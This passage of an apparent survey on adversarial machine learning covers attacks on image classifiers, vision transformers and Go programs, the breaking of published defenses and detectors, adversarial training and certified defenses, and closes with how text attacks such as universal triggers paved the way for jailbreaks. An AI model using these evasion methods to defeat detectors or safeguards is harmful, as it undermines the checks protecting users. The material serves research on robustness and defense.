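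A well-guarded commercial model would presumably have been harder to attack, because reading digits is an easy task, 0.3 is a large change, and the researchers had chosen the targets' training data themselves. Amazon's documentation also indicated that its classifier was a logistic regression, which is linear. Still, 800 queries is very few next to the about 119,000 that Lowd and Meek's median attack on the maximum entropy spam filter needed. Lowd and Meek's attacker, however, was looking for a nearly minimal disguise for one message, while the substitute can produce any number of altered images without further queries.

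Full access to a network still gives an attacker a large advantage, particularly when the network has been adversarially trained. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on small photographs, and seven steps of PGD with full access cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. Accuracy fell only to 64.2% when they computed the same attack on an independently trained copy, and only to 86.0% when the copy had not been adversarially trained.

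### Vision transformers

By 2021, researchers had a serious alternative to convolution, the vision transformer. It cuts an image into square patches, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It then turns each patch into a list of numbers. In each layer, a step called self-attention computes how relevant every patch is to every other one, and adds to each patch's list a weighted mixture of information from the rest. A patch in one corner can draw on the opposite corner in the first layer, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighborhood. Language models use the same basic design, with fragments of text in place of patches.

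A model that processes images so differently might well have different weaknesses, and some early results were encouraging. Shao, Shi and colleagues (*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, 2021) tested a range of published models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. The table compares one of the vision transformers they tested with a variant of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Both classify 77.6% of ordinary photographs correctly.

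| Limit on a 0–1 scale | In brightness levels | Vision transformer (ViT-S/16) | ResNet-50 variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 48.1% | 13.2% |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | 6.0% | below 1% |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The advantage in the top row is large, but that row allows changes of only about a quarter of one brightness level, which an ordinary image file can't store because it records only whole levels. The transformer's accuracy falls to 0.5% at a little over one level and to zero at two and a half. The standard test limit for ImageNet, 4 levels, is larger than any of these.

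Shao and colleagues still had an explanation for the difference. An image has broad, gradual variations (low frequencies) and fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next (high frequencies). They filtered the changes PGD had found to keep only one kind at a time. With a limit of 0.01, the ResNet-50 variant kept 59.0% accuracy against the low-frequency part and 3.3% against the high-frequency part. A vision transformer kept 55.8% and 33.4%, respectively. The transformer apparently relied less on fine detail, where changes caused much of the damage to the convolutional network. Adding convolution-like layers in front of a transformer improved its ordinary accuracy but made it easier to attack.

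Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) concluded more cautiously, in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, that vision transformers are at least as robust as comparable ResNets if they are first trained on enough data, a stage called pre-training. The pre-training sets ranged from 1.3 million to 300 million images, and their size mattered most for natural damage such as blur, noise and fog. Transformers pre-trained on the smallest set handled this damage worse than ResNets, while those pre-trained on the largest set mostly handled it better.

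Whether ResNets or transformers were more robust to deliberate attacks depended on the attack. When each pixel could change by at most one brightness level, ResNets pre-trained on the medium-sized dataset did better than transformers against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, but worse against projected gradient descent, which takes several. Bhojanapalli and colleagues think this is because the transformer's first layer processes each patch as a block, which makes the first gradient a better guide to coordinated changes over a wide area. This benefit to the attacker disappears after several steps. All the models lost accuracy under both attacks.

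### Comparing like with like

Early comparisons of convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and vision transformers often varied the design, dataset and training recipe all at once. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that researchers had been comparing ResNet-50, a CNN with 25 million parameters, to vision transformers with 86 million, and had trained the two on different data for different lengths of time. They instead compared ResNet-50 to DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, and trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 passes through the data. The two models reached nearly identical accuracy, 76.8% and 76.9%.

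Most of the gap went away. With a limit of 0.001, Bai and colleagues measured 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack for the transformer and 17.8% for ResNet-50. With a limit of 4 brightness levels, both fell to 0%. Shao and colleagues had measured 43.1% at 0.001 for a transformer of the same size, trained by its designers with a different recipe that included learning from another network's answers. The two studies tested different samples of photographs, but their transformer results differ by 21 points, about five times the gap Bai and colleagues found between the transformer and ResNet-50.

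Comparing two models at 0% isn't very informative, so Bai and colleagues also adversarially trained both and attacked them again with a limit of 4 levels.

| Adversarially trained model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.5% | 35.5% |

ReLU and GELU are nonlinear functions that networks apply between layers. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, while GELU is a smooth curve with a similar shape. Convolutional networks traditionally used ReLU, and transformers used GELU. Replacing ReLU with GELU raised ResNet-50's score by nine points, to within a hundredth of a point of the transformer's. Someone who compared only the first and third rows would have credited self-attention with an improvement that came from this much smaller design choice.

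The same thing happened with a quite different attack, which pastes up to four textured patches over at most a tenth of the image. Under this attack, the transformer's accuracy was 47.7% and ResNet-50's was only 19.7%. But the transformer's training recipe included CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another and so trains the network on partly covered objects. When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with CutMix and a second kind of random alteration, its accuracy under the attack rose to 52.4%.

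The recipes in the "matched training" were not identical, because each model failed under parts of the other's. Adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with the transformer's optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. The transformer's adversarial training also collapsed, to about 4% accuracy under a short PGD attack, until the researchers gradually introduced the random image alterations in its recipe, which raised accuracy to about 44%. Shao and colleagues deliberately avoided a common recipe, arguing that one setting could favor some models over others, and used models that their own designers had tuned. A common recipe is better for finding out what self-attention alone contributes, while individually tuned models are better for predicting how the models people use will behave.

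Bai and colleagues did find one advantage of the transformer that remained after their controls. On photographs that are hard for natural reasons, such as an object being partly hidden or in fog, the transformer got 12.2% right and the best-trained ResNet-50 got 6.3%. They attribute this gain to self-attention. Switching to a transformer therefore improved accuracy on unusual photographs that nobody had optimized against the model under test, but did little against an attacker.

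### Do attacks cross between the two designs?

A defender could combine vision transformers with convolutional networks if attacks on one seldom worked on the other. Mahmood and colleagues first confirmed that vision transformers are vulnerable to white-box attacks. PGD reduced their accuracy on ImageNet to 0% with changes limited to about 16 brightness levels per pixel. They then measured how well attacks transferred among vision transformers, ResNets and Big Transfer models, which are convolutional networks pre-trained on a larger dataset. Each entry shows how often a change made to fool the model on the left also fooled the model at the top, among photographs that both had originally classified correctly.

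| Made for | Vision transformer (ViT-L-16) | ResNet-152 | Big Transfer (BiT-152x4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-B-16) | 89.1% | 40.1% | 27.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.8% | 86.7% | 24.4% |
| Big Transfer (BiT-50x1) | 8.4% | 18.7% | 24.9% |

Transfer is high among vision transformers and among ResNets, but low between the two groups, especially from ResNets to transformers. Differences in training and image size seem to block transfer about as well as the difference between convolution and attention. The Big Transfer models are convolutional, like ResNets, yet changes made for them seldom fooled ResNets or even other Big Transfer models. Mahmood and colleagues also tested a version of ViT-L-16 that has the same design as the standard one but takes larger images. Changes made for ViT-B-16 fooled the standard version 89.1% of the time and the larger-image version only 39.6% of the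 time.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found even less transfer. Changes made for a large vision transformer lowered a ResNet's accuracy by 1.8 points, and changes made for the ResNet lowered the transformer's accuracy by 0.6 points. But they allowed changes of only one brightness level, while Mahmood and colleagues allowed about 16. Larger changes had also transferred much better between the digit networks of 2013. These rates are also lower bounds, since a better method may transfer more. *Patch-Fool* (2022) cites two such methods from 2021, both for attacks made on vision transformers.

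Mahmood and colleagues built the obvious defense, which randomly chooses between a vision transformer and a Big Transfer model for each input. An image altered to target only the transformer would also fool the other model 26.3% of the time, so it would fool the pair about 63% of the time on average. This suggests that the pair should keep about 37% accuracy on such images, where the transformer alone keeps none.

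An attacker who knows about both models can attack them together. The researchers computed a weighted sum of the two models' gradients, scaling the transformer's gradient by how much attention it gave to each part of the image. They then changed the image in repeated steps, using the sign of that sum. The attack succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet. Images that fool both models were evidently common, and the low transfer rates had shown only that an attack on one model rarely finds them.

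The pair did much better against attackers without access to the parameters. Under an attack that could send 10,000 queries per image, it kept 32 percentage points more accuracy than a single model on ImageNet, and 66 points more on a set of small photographs. Part of that gain may come from the random choice between models, since the same image can get two different answers, which would disrupt a search that relies on each answer. An attacker could probably undo some of that disruption by repeating each query.

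### What more recent comparisons add

The dispute over vision transformers has narrowed since 2021 but has not fully ended. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, sides with Bai and colleagues, concluding that convolutional networks can match or beat vision transformers against strong gradient attacks under controlled conditions, and that transformers are more fragile during adversarial training. It also describes an attack that treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position, and slightly shifts the positions. This sharply reduces the accuracy of vision transformers, while convolutional networks stay fairly stable. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) likewise cites two studies that found no inherent advantage for transformers, but it also cites a 2024 method that makes them more robust than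 convolutional networks by changing how the transformers are trained.

By contrast, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) measured how much different models depend on each frequency band, and found that three vision transformers relied on more robust features than convolutional networks did. This supports Shao and colleagues' explanation, but the measurement only shows which patterns the models use, not what a determined attacker can do to them. The paper also notes that the best convolutional networks can be about as robust, and it found no relation between a model's robustness and its number of parameters.

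These results are largely consistent. Vision transformers trained in the usual way do seem less sensitive to fine detail, which helps against changes smaller than about one brightness level. But at the larger changes researchers normally allow, models of either design keep almost no accuracy without adversarial training. Among adversarially trained models, the training recipe matters about as much as the design.

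Many current systems combine an image network with a language model so that users can ask questions about a picture. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that images altered to fool one of these vision-language models can also fool others. They work less well on commercial models, whose image networks probably differ more from those an attacker can obtain.

### Go programs

Image classifiers may be a special case because they answer immediately and from pixels alone. Programs that play the board game Go, by contrast, work with discrete stones and search through many possible continuations before each move. They also learn by playing millions of games against themselves, which ought to expose them to an opponent looking for mistakes. The best are far stronger than any human player.

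In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, one of the strongest Go AIs. They held KataGo fixed and trained a second program only to beat it. Such an opponent, which learns moves that make one particular victim lose, is called an adversarial policy. Theirs won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. Its main strategy is to get KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and the capture decides the game. The strategy also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training of the adversary, and a strong human player learned to use it without a computer's help.

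In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses for the Go program KataGo. The first was to train it on hand-constructed positions that showed the attack. The second was to alternate, over many rounds, between training a new attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer trained from scratch. Some defenses stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

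The vision transformer also learned by self-play, so we can't tell from its failure how much was due to its design and how much to its training. If programs of equal skill rarely build such rings against each other, a network of either design gets little practice at judging them. But lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, because the other two defenses included such positions in training, and most of the reliable new attacks were still variations on the ring.

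## Why did most defenses for image classifiers fail, and which survived?

The defenses for Go programs failed in a way that image researchers had already seen many times. A team would publish a defense after showing that existing attacks failed against it, and someone else would then break it with an attack designed for that particular defense. Between 2017 and 2020, Nicholas Carlini and various co-authors re-tested 32 published defenses in three batches and explained what had gone wrong.

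Many of the tests used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles, each 32 by 32 pixels. The usual L-infinity limit for attacks on it is 8 brightness levels out of 255.

### Ten detectors

By 2017 several teams had given up on labelling adversarial examples correctly and were only trying to detect them, so that a system could refuse to answer. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against a strong general-purpose attack by someone who doesn't know a detector exists. One of the six, a small network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99% of simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the stronger attacks, but also flagged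 28% of ordinary photographs as adversarial.

They then attacked with full knowledge of each detector. When the detector was a separate network, they treated it and the classifier as a single classifier with one extra label, "altered", whose score is

$$(Z_D+1)\,Z_{\max}.$$

Here $Z_{\max}$ is the highest score among the ordinary labels, and $Z_D$ is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image. Suppose $Z_{\max}$ is 10. If $Z_D$ is 0.2, "altered" scores 12 and becomes the output. If $Z_D$ is −0.3, "altered" scores only 7, so the classifier outputs the highest-scoring ordinary label. An attacker can run a standard attack on this combined classifier, and any image that gets the wrong ordinary label has fooled both networks.

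The table shows the average L2 distance the attacker had to move an image to fool four of the detectors as well as the classifier.

| Detector | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | (baseline) |
| Extra label for adversarial examples | 2.26 | under 5% farther |
| Separate detector network | 2.31 | under 5% farther |
| Estimate of how typical the image is of its label | 3.81 | detector already ineffective |
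| Disagreement when parts of the network are switched off | 3.68 | about five times as far |

The last of these runs the classifier 30 times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and flags the image if the answers vary. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the altered images. They then searched for changes that fooled many versions of the network at once, each with different units switched off, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. They considered this detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken, although the changes to photographs were still invisible.

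Another detector relied on a statistical difference between altered and ordinary digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border that the dataset's makers had left around each digit. Border pixels are almost always black in ordinary digits, and the usual attacks had brightened them slightly. An attack limited to the patterns of variation found in ordinary digits escaped detection, and altered photographs did not show the difference at all.

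Combining detectors didn't help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combinations of weak defenses were not significantly harder to beat than the individual defenses, even when those seemed to complement each other.

### Defenses that hide the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without proving it. Seven relied on what the study calls obfuscated gradients. The attacker can no longer follow the gradient to find adversarial examples, but those examples still exist.

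For example, suppose a classifier reads a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, computes the score $0.56-x$, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. An input of 0.53 scores 0.03, so the answer is "cat". The attacker may move $x$ by at most 0.05. The gradient shows that the score falls as $x$ rises, so the attacker raises $x$ to 0.57. The score is now −0.01, and the classifier answers "dog".

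Now the designer adds a step that rounds $x$ to the nearest tenth before computing the score. The input 0.53 becomes 0.5 and scores 0.06. Nudging $x$ to 0.531 doesn't change the score, because 0.531 also rounds to 0.5. The gradient is zero, so an attack that follows the gradient never changes $x$. A tester who used only that attack would count this input as robust. But 0.57 rounds to 0.6, which scores −0.04, so the same change as before still changes the label from cat to dog.

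Athalye and colleagues got around such steps by computing the score with the real defense, but replacing the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. In the example, the attacker computes the gradient as if rounding returned $x$ unchanged, which gives −1, the same value as before the designer added rounding.

Other defenses made random changes to the image or the network, so a gradient computed for one random choice was often wrong for the next. Attackers got around these by averaging the gradient over many random choices. A few defenses passed the image through such a long chain of computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large, and approximations worked against these too.

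The table gives four of the results. The datasets and limits differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Defense | Accuracy its designers reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the image from patches of clean images, and similar transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| Coding each brightness value as a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
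| Randomly resizing and padding the image | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image toward more probable images before classifying it | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the resizing defense had considered an attack that averages over many random choices, and had dismissed it as computationally impossible.

Evaluators can often recognise a hidden gradient from attack results that don't make sense, even without knowing its cause. In the rounding example, 30% of permitted inputs fool the classifier, so a tester who tries a few at random will soon find one, while the gradient attack finds none. The gradient attack fails even if the attacker may move $x$ anywhere between 0 and 1, though no classifier can withstand an attacker with no limit. Athalye and colleagues list three other warning signs: a single large step works better than many small ones, a black-box attack works better than a white-box one, or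 a larger limit doesn't raise the success rate.

One of these signs was already in the published results for the defense that codes brightness as ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy against their own white-box attack, but only 67% against adversarial examples made for a different network. The second attack was more effective even though it used less information about the defended network. The attack by Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy to 30%.

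### Thirteen defenses that had passed adaptive tests

Researchers responded to the criticism by adding adaptive tests. Almost no new defenses came with one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues checked whether better testing had produced better defenses. They picked thirteen defenses, each illustrating a different idea, from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The thirteen aren't a random sample, but Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defense they had originally selected, so they didn't leave out any that withstood the attacks.

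One defense was designed to make the gradient useless beyond a minute distance from the image. It kept only the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image altered which values survived and made the score jump. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when they added adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

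Another defense added random noise to the image and flagged it if the scores shifted in an unusual way. Ordinary attacks produce unusual scores because they push an image either barely past the decision boundary or much too far past it. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until its scores matched that image's. The defense had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, but it detected only 17% of these attacks. When they also averaged over the noise, the defense detected none of them.

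The designers of these defenses had generally tried to attack them, but often with an adaptive attack written for an earlier defense. Others had maximized a quantity that didn't correspond closely enough to fooling the system, so even a perfect search would have failed to find a working attack. Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. But they had to tailor each attack by hand, and they concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing. Researchers who re-tested defenses for language models in 2025 ran into the same problem.

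### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

So many detectors failed that there may be a deeper reason than poor testing. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that anyone with a detector robust up to a distance $\epsilon$ can turn it into a classifier robust up to $\epsilon/2$.

Suppose the detector is robust up to distance 8, meaning that it labels the original image correctly and, for every image within 8 of the original, either gives the correct label or refuses to answer. An attacker alters the original by at most 4. If the detector answers, its label is correct. If it refuses, we search all the images within 4 of the altered one until we find one that it accepts. At least one exists, because the detector accepts the original, which is within 4. The image we find is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, so the detector's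 label for it is correct. We now have a classifier that always answers correctly when the change is no larger than 4.

The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search would take far too long with a real network, so the theorem doesn't rule out good detectors. Tramèr uses it to check whether a claim is plausible. Nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust just by using more computation on each image, so if a detector implies a slow classifier with record robustness, the detector deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have built that classifier. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 against changes with an L2 size of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at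 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30%.

Passing the check is only weak evidence that a detector works, because the check only flags claims that are too good to be plausible. One of the two detectors that passed was the noise-based one, whose detection rate Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced to zero.

The theorem still allows detectors to withstand changes twice as large as classifiers can, and provably robust detectors have almost exactly achieved this. The best provably robust classifier got 39% of CIFAR-10 images right against changes of up to 4 brightness levels, while a provably robust detector reached 37% against changes of up to 8.

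### Adversarial training

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy claimed for two of their nine defenses. Both used adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues chooses the network's parameters $\theta$ by solving

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted changes, $f_\theta$ is the network and $L$ is the loss. The expression after the minimum is the adversarial risk, the average loss when an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each image. Training looks for the parameters that make it smallest.

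The training program can only approximate the most damaging change. For each batch of images, it runs several steps of projected gradient descent against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping their original labels. For the three-pixel cat, the program would train on the altered image (92, 158, 192) with the label "cat" until the image's score was positive, then look for a new attack on the new weights.

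The result of adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack used during training. A network with the brightness coding was trained against a weak attack and reached 30% robust accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' training reached 47% without any coding. The defense that kept only the largest values in each layer also did far worse than plain adversarial training. Adding a defense that hides the gradient makes the network less robust than adversarial training alone, because it weakens the attack that generates the training examples.

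Mądry and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10 has held up fairly well compared with the other defenses. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, tests them with AutoAttack and any stronger attacks that people report. It lists the network's accuracy under attack as 44.04%, about six points below the figure Mądry and colleagues reported.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, however. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Designers can reduce this by using shorter attacks. For example, the four main ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained against attacks of only three steps.

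It also makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with undefended ones of the same or a closely related design. On average, the robust models' accuracy on ordinary images was 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 under the 8-level limit, 8.5 points lower on ImageNet, and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs instead of ten. Some of the CIFAR comparisons are approximate because no undefended figure existed for the exact design, but the ImageNet ones are direct. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) likewise estimates that vision transformers lose about 10% of ordinary accuracy.

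Athalye and colleagues also point out that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If these are scaled from 0 to 1, changing all of them by 8 levels has an L2 size of about 1.74. Moving just three of them from one end of the scale to the other has almost the same L2 size, 1.73. Training under the L-infinity limit includes many changes like the first but none like the second. Designers can train against several kinds of change, but they then face trade-offs between them and still have to think of each kind in advance.

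### Defenses with a proof

A certified defense comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the output, so its guarantee also holds against future attacks. Randomized smoothing is the best-known certified defense that works on large networks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its standard guarantee in 2019.

The defender makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every number in each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The network classifies all the copies, and the system returns the most common label. If the leading label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, then no change with an L2 size smaller than

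$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the answer. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ tells how many standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve one must go to have a share $p$ of the curve to the left. It is about 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the certified radius is therefore 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

Suppose the decision boundary is flat. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the "cat" side, the original must be 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the boundary, or 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. Moving it that far straight toward the boundary would put it on the boundary, where the copies split evenly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so with any other shape the original can move at least as far before the answer changes.

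A radius of 0.64 allows only a small change. If the attacker spreads it evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each number changes by about 3 brightness levels. In a typical ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 numbers, each changes by 0.4 of a level.

The defender also has to estimate the probabilities by classifying many copies. Even if all 1,000 of 1,000 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is above 0.993, which limits the radius to about 1.23. More noise would give a larger radius, but the network must still recognise the object through it. On ImageNet, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% of photographs against changes with an L2 size below 0.5.

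Other methods prove robustness within L-infinity limits by calculating how far a permitted change can shift the values in each layer. RobustBench includes a small CIFAR-10 network of this kind. Its proof guarantees 32.24% robust accuracy within 8 levels, and the best attack leaves it with 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. But the network classifies only 44.73% of ordinary photographs correctly.

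### Where robust accuracy stands

These are some of the entries in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking as of April 2026, under the 8-level limit.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0% |
| Small network with a proof | 44.73% | 32.64% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

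Adversarial training has improved by almost 30 points since Mądry and colleagues, largely through bigger networks and many more training images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network with 300 million artificial images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, still lists that network first. No entry in the ranking is newer than 2024, which may mean that progress has stalled, or only that many researchers have moved on to language models.

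MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations in its activations. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported 75.28% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, which would have been a record. An adaptive attack that replaced the new step with a smooth approximation lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's accuracy. RobustBench lists a similar drop on CIFAR-100, from 44.78% to 42.25%, just under the best score of 42.66%.

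On ImageNet, where an attack can change each pixel value by at most 4 levels, Amini and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 62.12%, up from the previous best of 59.56%. Since both CIFAR gains disappeared under an adaptive attack, roughly 60% is a safer estimate of the best robust accuracy on ImageNet.

Bunzel points out that the best undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers reach 99.5% accuracy, so the best robust network makes over ten times as many mistakes on ordinary photographs. The gap in the table is only a point because the undefended network listed there is less accurate than the best ones.

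Bartoldson and colleagues also tried to predict how far adversarial training could go. They trained networks of eight sizes on different amounts and qualities of artificial data, and fitted the loss with a formula which, for data of perfect quality, is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. Larger networks shrink the first term and more data shrinks the second, but neither affects $E$. The fitted value of $E$ corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting close to that would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Their best network took a little over $10^{21}$.

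Bartoldson and colleagues wondered why the curve would level off below 100%, so three of them looked at the 2,629 altered photographs that had fooled their best network. The three labeled only about 64% of them correctly. If people would label the other 7,371 test images correctly, human accuracy is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged that 727 of the altered images no longer matched their labels. Some were just unclear, but 39% led the network and most of the human viewers to the same wrong answer. In those images, the attack had in effect drawn a different object. Excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%.

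The two 90% figures agree closely, which is suggestive, but neither is very secure. One is an extrapolation across nearly nine orders of magnitude from a single family of networks, and the other relies on three people who knew what the experiment was for. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, so the human figure doesn't measure how people would do against attacks designed for them. Still, the finding that some "failures" are reasonable answers to altered pictures seems solid, so 73.71% somewhat understates how well the best network does. With the doubtful images removed, an attacker can still fool it on one photograph in five.

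### Were small pixel changes ever a realistic threat?

In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that most papers on defenses studied a game with little connection to any real security problem. In that game, the attacker gets a particular image and can make only tiny changes to it. But a person who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, add a border or choose another picture, and won't care whether the changes are visible. The spammers who covered their image text with random patterns had already made such visible changes.

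Carlini and colleagues reply that the small-change test is only a minimum standard, which a classifier should meet before anyone trusts it against larger changes. Fixed limits also help settle disputes. Athalye and colleagues always attacked a defense within the limits its designers had set, so nobody could object that the attack had exceeded them.

This reply is convincing when a classifier fails the test, as nearly all have. It is a much weaker reason to adopt a classifier that passes, because adversarial training prepares a network for the changes the test permits and helps much less against others. Judging by Bunzel's average, a company that switched to a robust ImageNet classifier would lose about 8.5 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. It would gain almost nothing if its users had no reason to deceive the system, and users who did have a reason would be unlikely to limit themselves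 to changes of at most 4 brightness levels.

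## How does a jailbreak resemble an adversarial image, and how does it differ?

Image research usually limits how far an attacker can change a given picture. Jailbreaks have no obvious equivalent limit, because the attacker can type anything and doesn't have to stay close to an original text. Text also makes the attacker's search harder, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. Researchers faced both problems years before chatbots, when they attacked simpler text models, and the first successful automated jailbreaks reused much of that work.

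### Adding text instead of changing it

A small change to an image doesn't change its correct label, but changing one word of a sentence can change the correct answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided this problem by adding text without altering the original. They attacked programs that answer a question by picking out words from a Wikipedia paragraph. To each paragraph they added a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. If the question was which city Tesla moved to in 1880, they might add that Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881.

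The average score of sixteen published programs fell from 75% to 36%, with partial credit for partly correct answers. In a second attack, on four of the programs, the attacker could add any string of English words, grammatical or not, and choose the words by querying each program thousands of times. The average score of those four programs fell to 7%. People who read paragraphs with one added sentence lost only 3.4 points.

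The reading programs missed a difference that mattered, which Jia and Liang describe as the opposite of the mistake an image classifier makes when a small, irrelevant change to a picture of a bus leads it to call the bus an ostrich.

Training one program on paragraphs with added sentences raised its score under attack from 35% to 70%. But when the added sentence came at the beginning of the paragraph instead of the end and drew on a new set of wrong answers, the retrained program scored 39%, against 34% for the original. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the wrong answers it had seen before.

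Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short piece of text that would cause the same error whatever the input. They searched for the added text $a$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(\tilde y,\,f(a;t))\big],$$

where $t$ is an ordinary input from the dataset $T$, $f$ is the model, and the loss $L$ is small when the model gives the wrong answer $\tilde y$ that the attacker wants. The search needs full access to a model, but once it has succeeded, anyone can reuse the result, as spammers could reuse a list of good words.

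One target was a set of models that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, adding a single word to it cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1%. The word also worked on a model that had not been used to find it.

Much of this came from the training data, where certain words appeared mostly in contradictory sentences. When Wallace and colleagues attacked with the words most strongly associated with contradiction, chosen without using gradients, one model's accuracy fell below 4%. This closely resembles a good-word attack on a spam filter, except that the target is a deep network.

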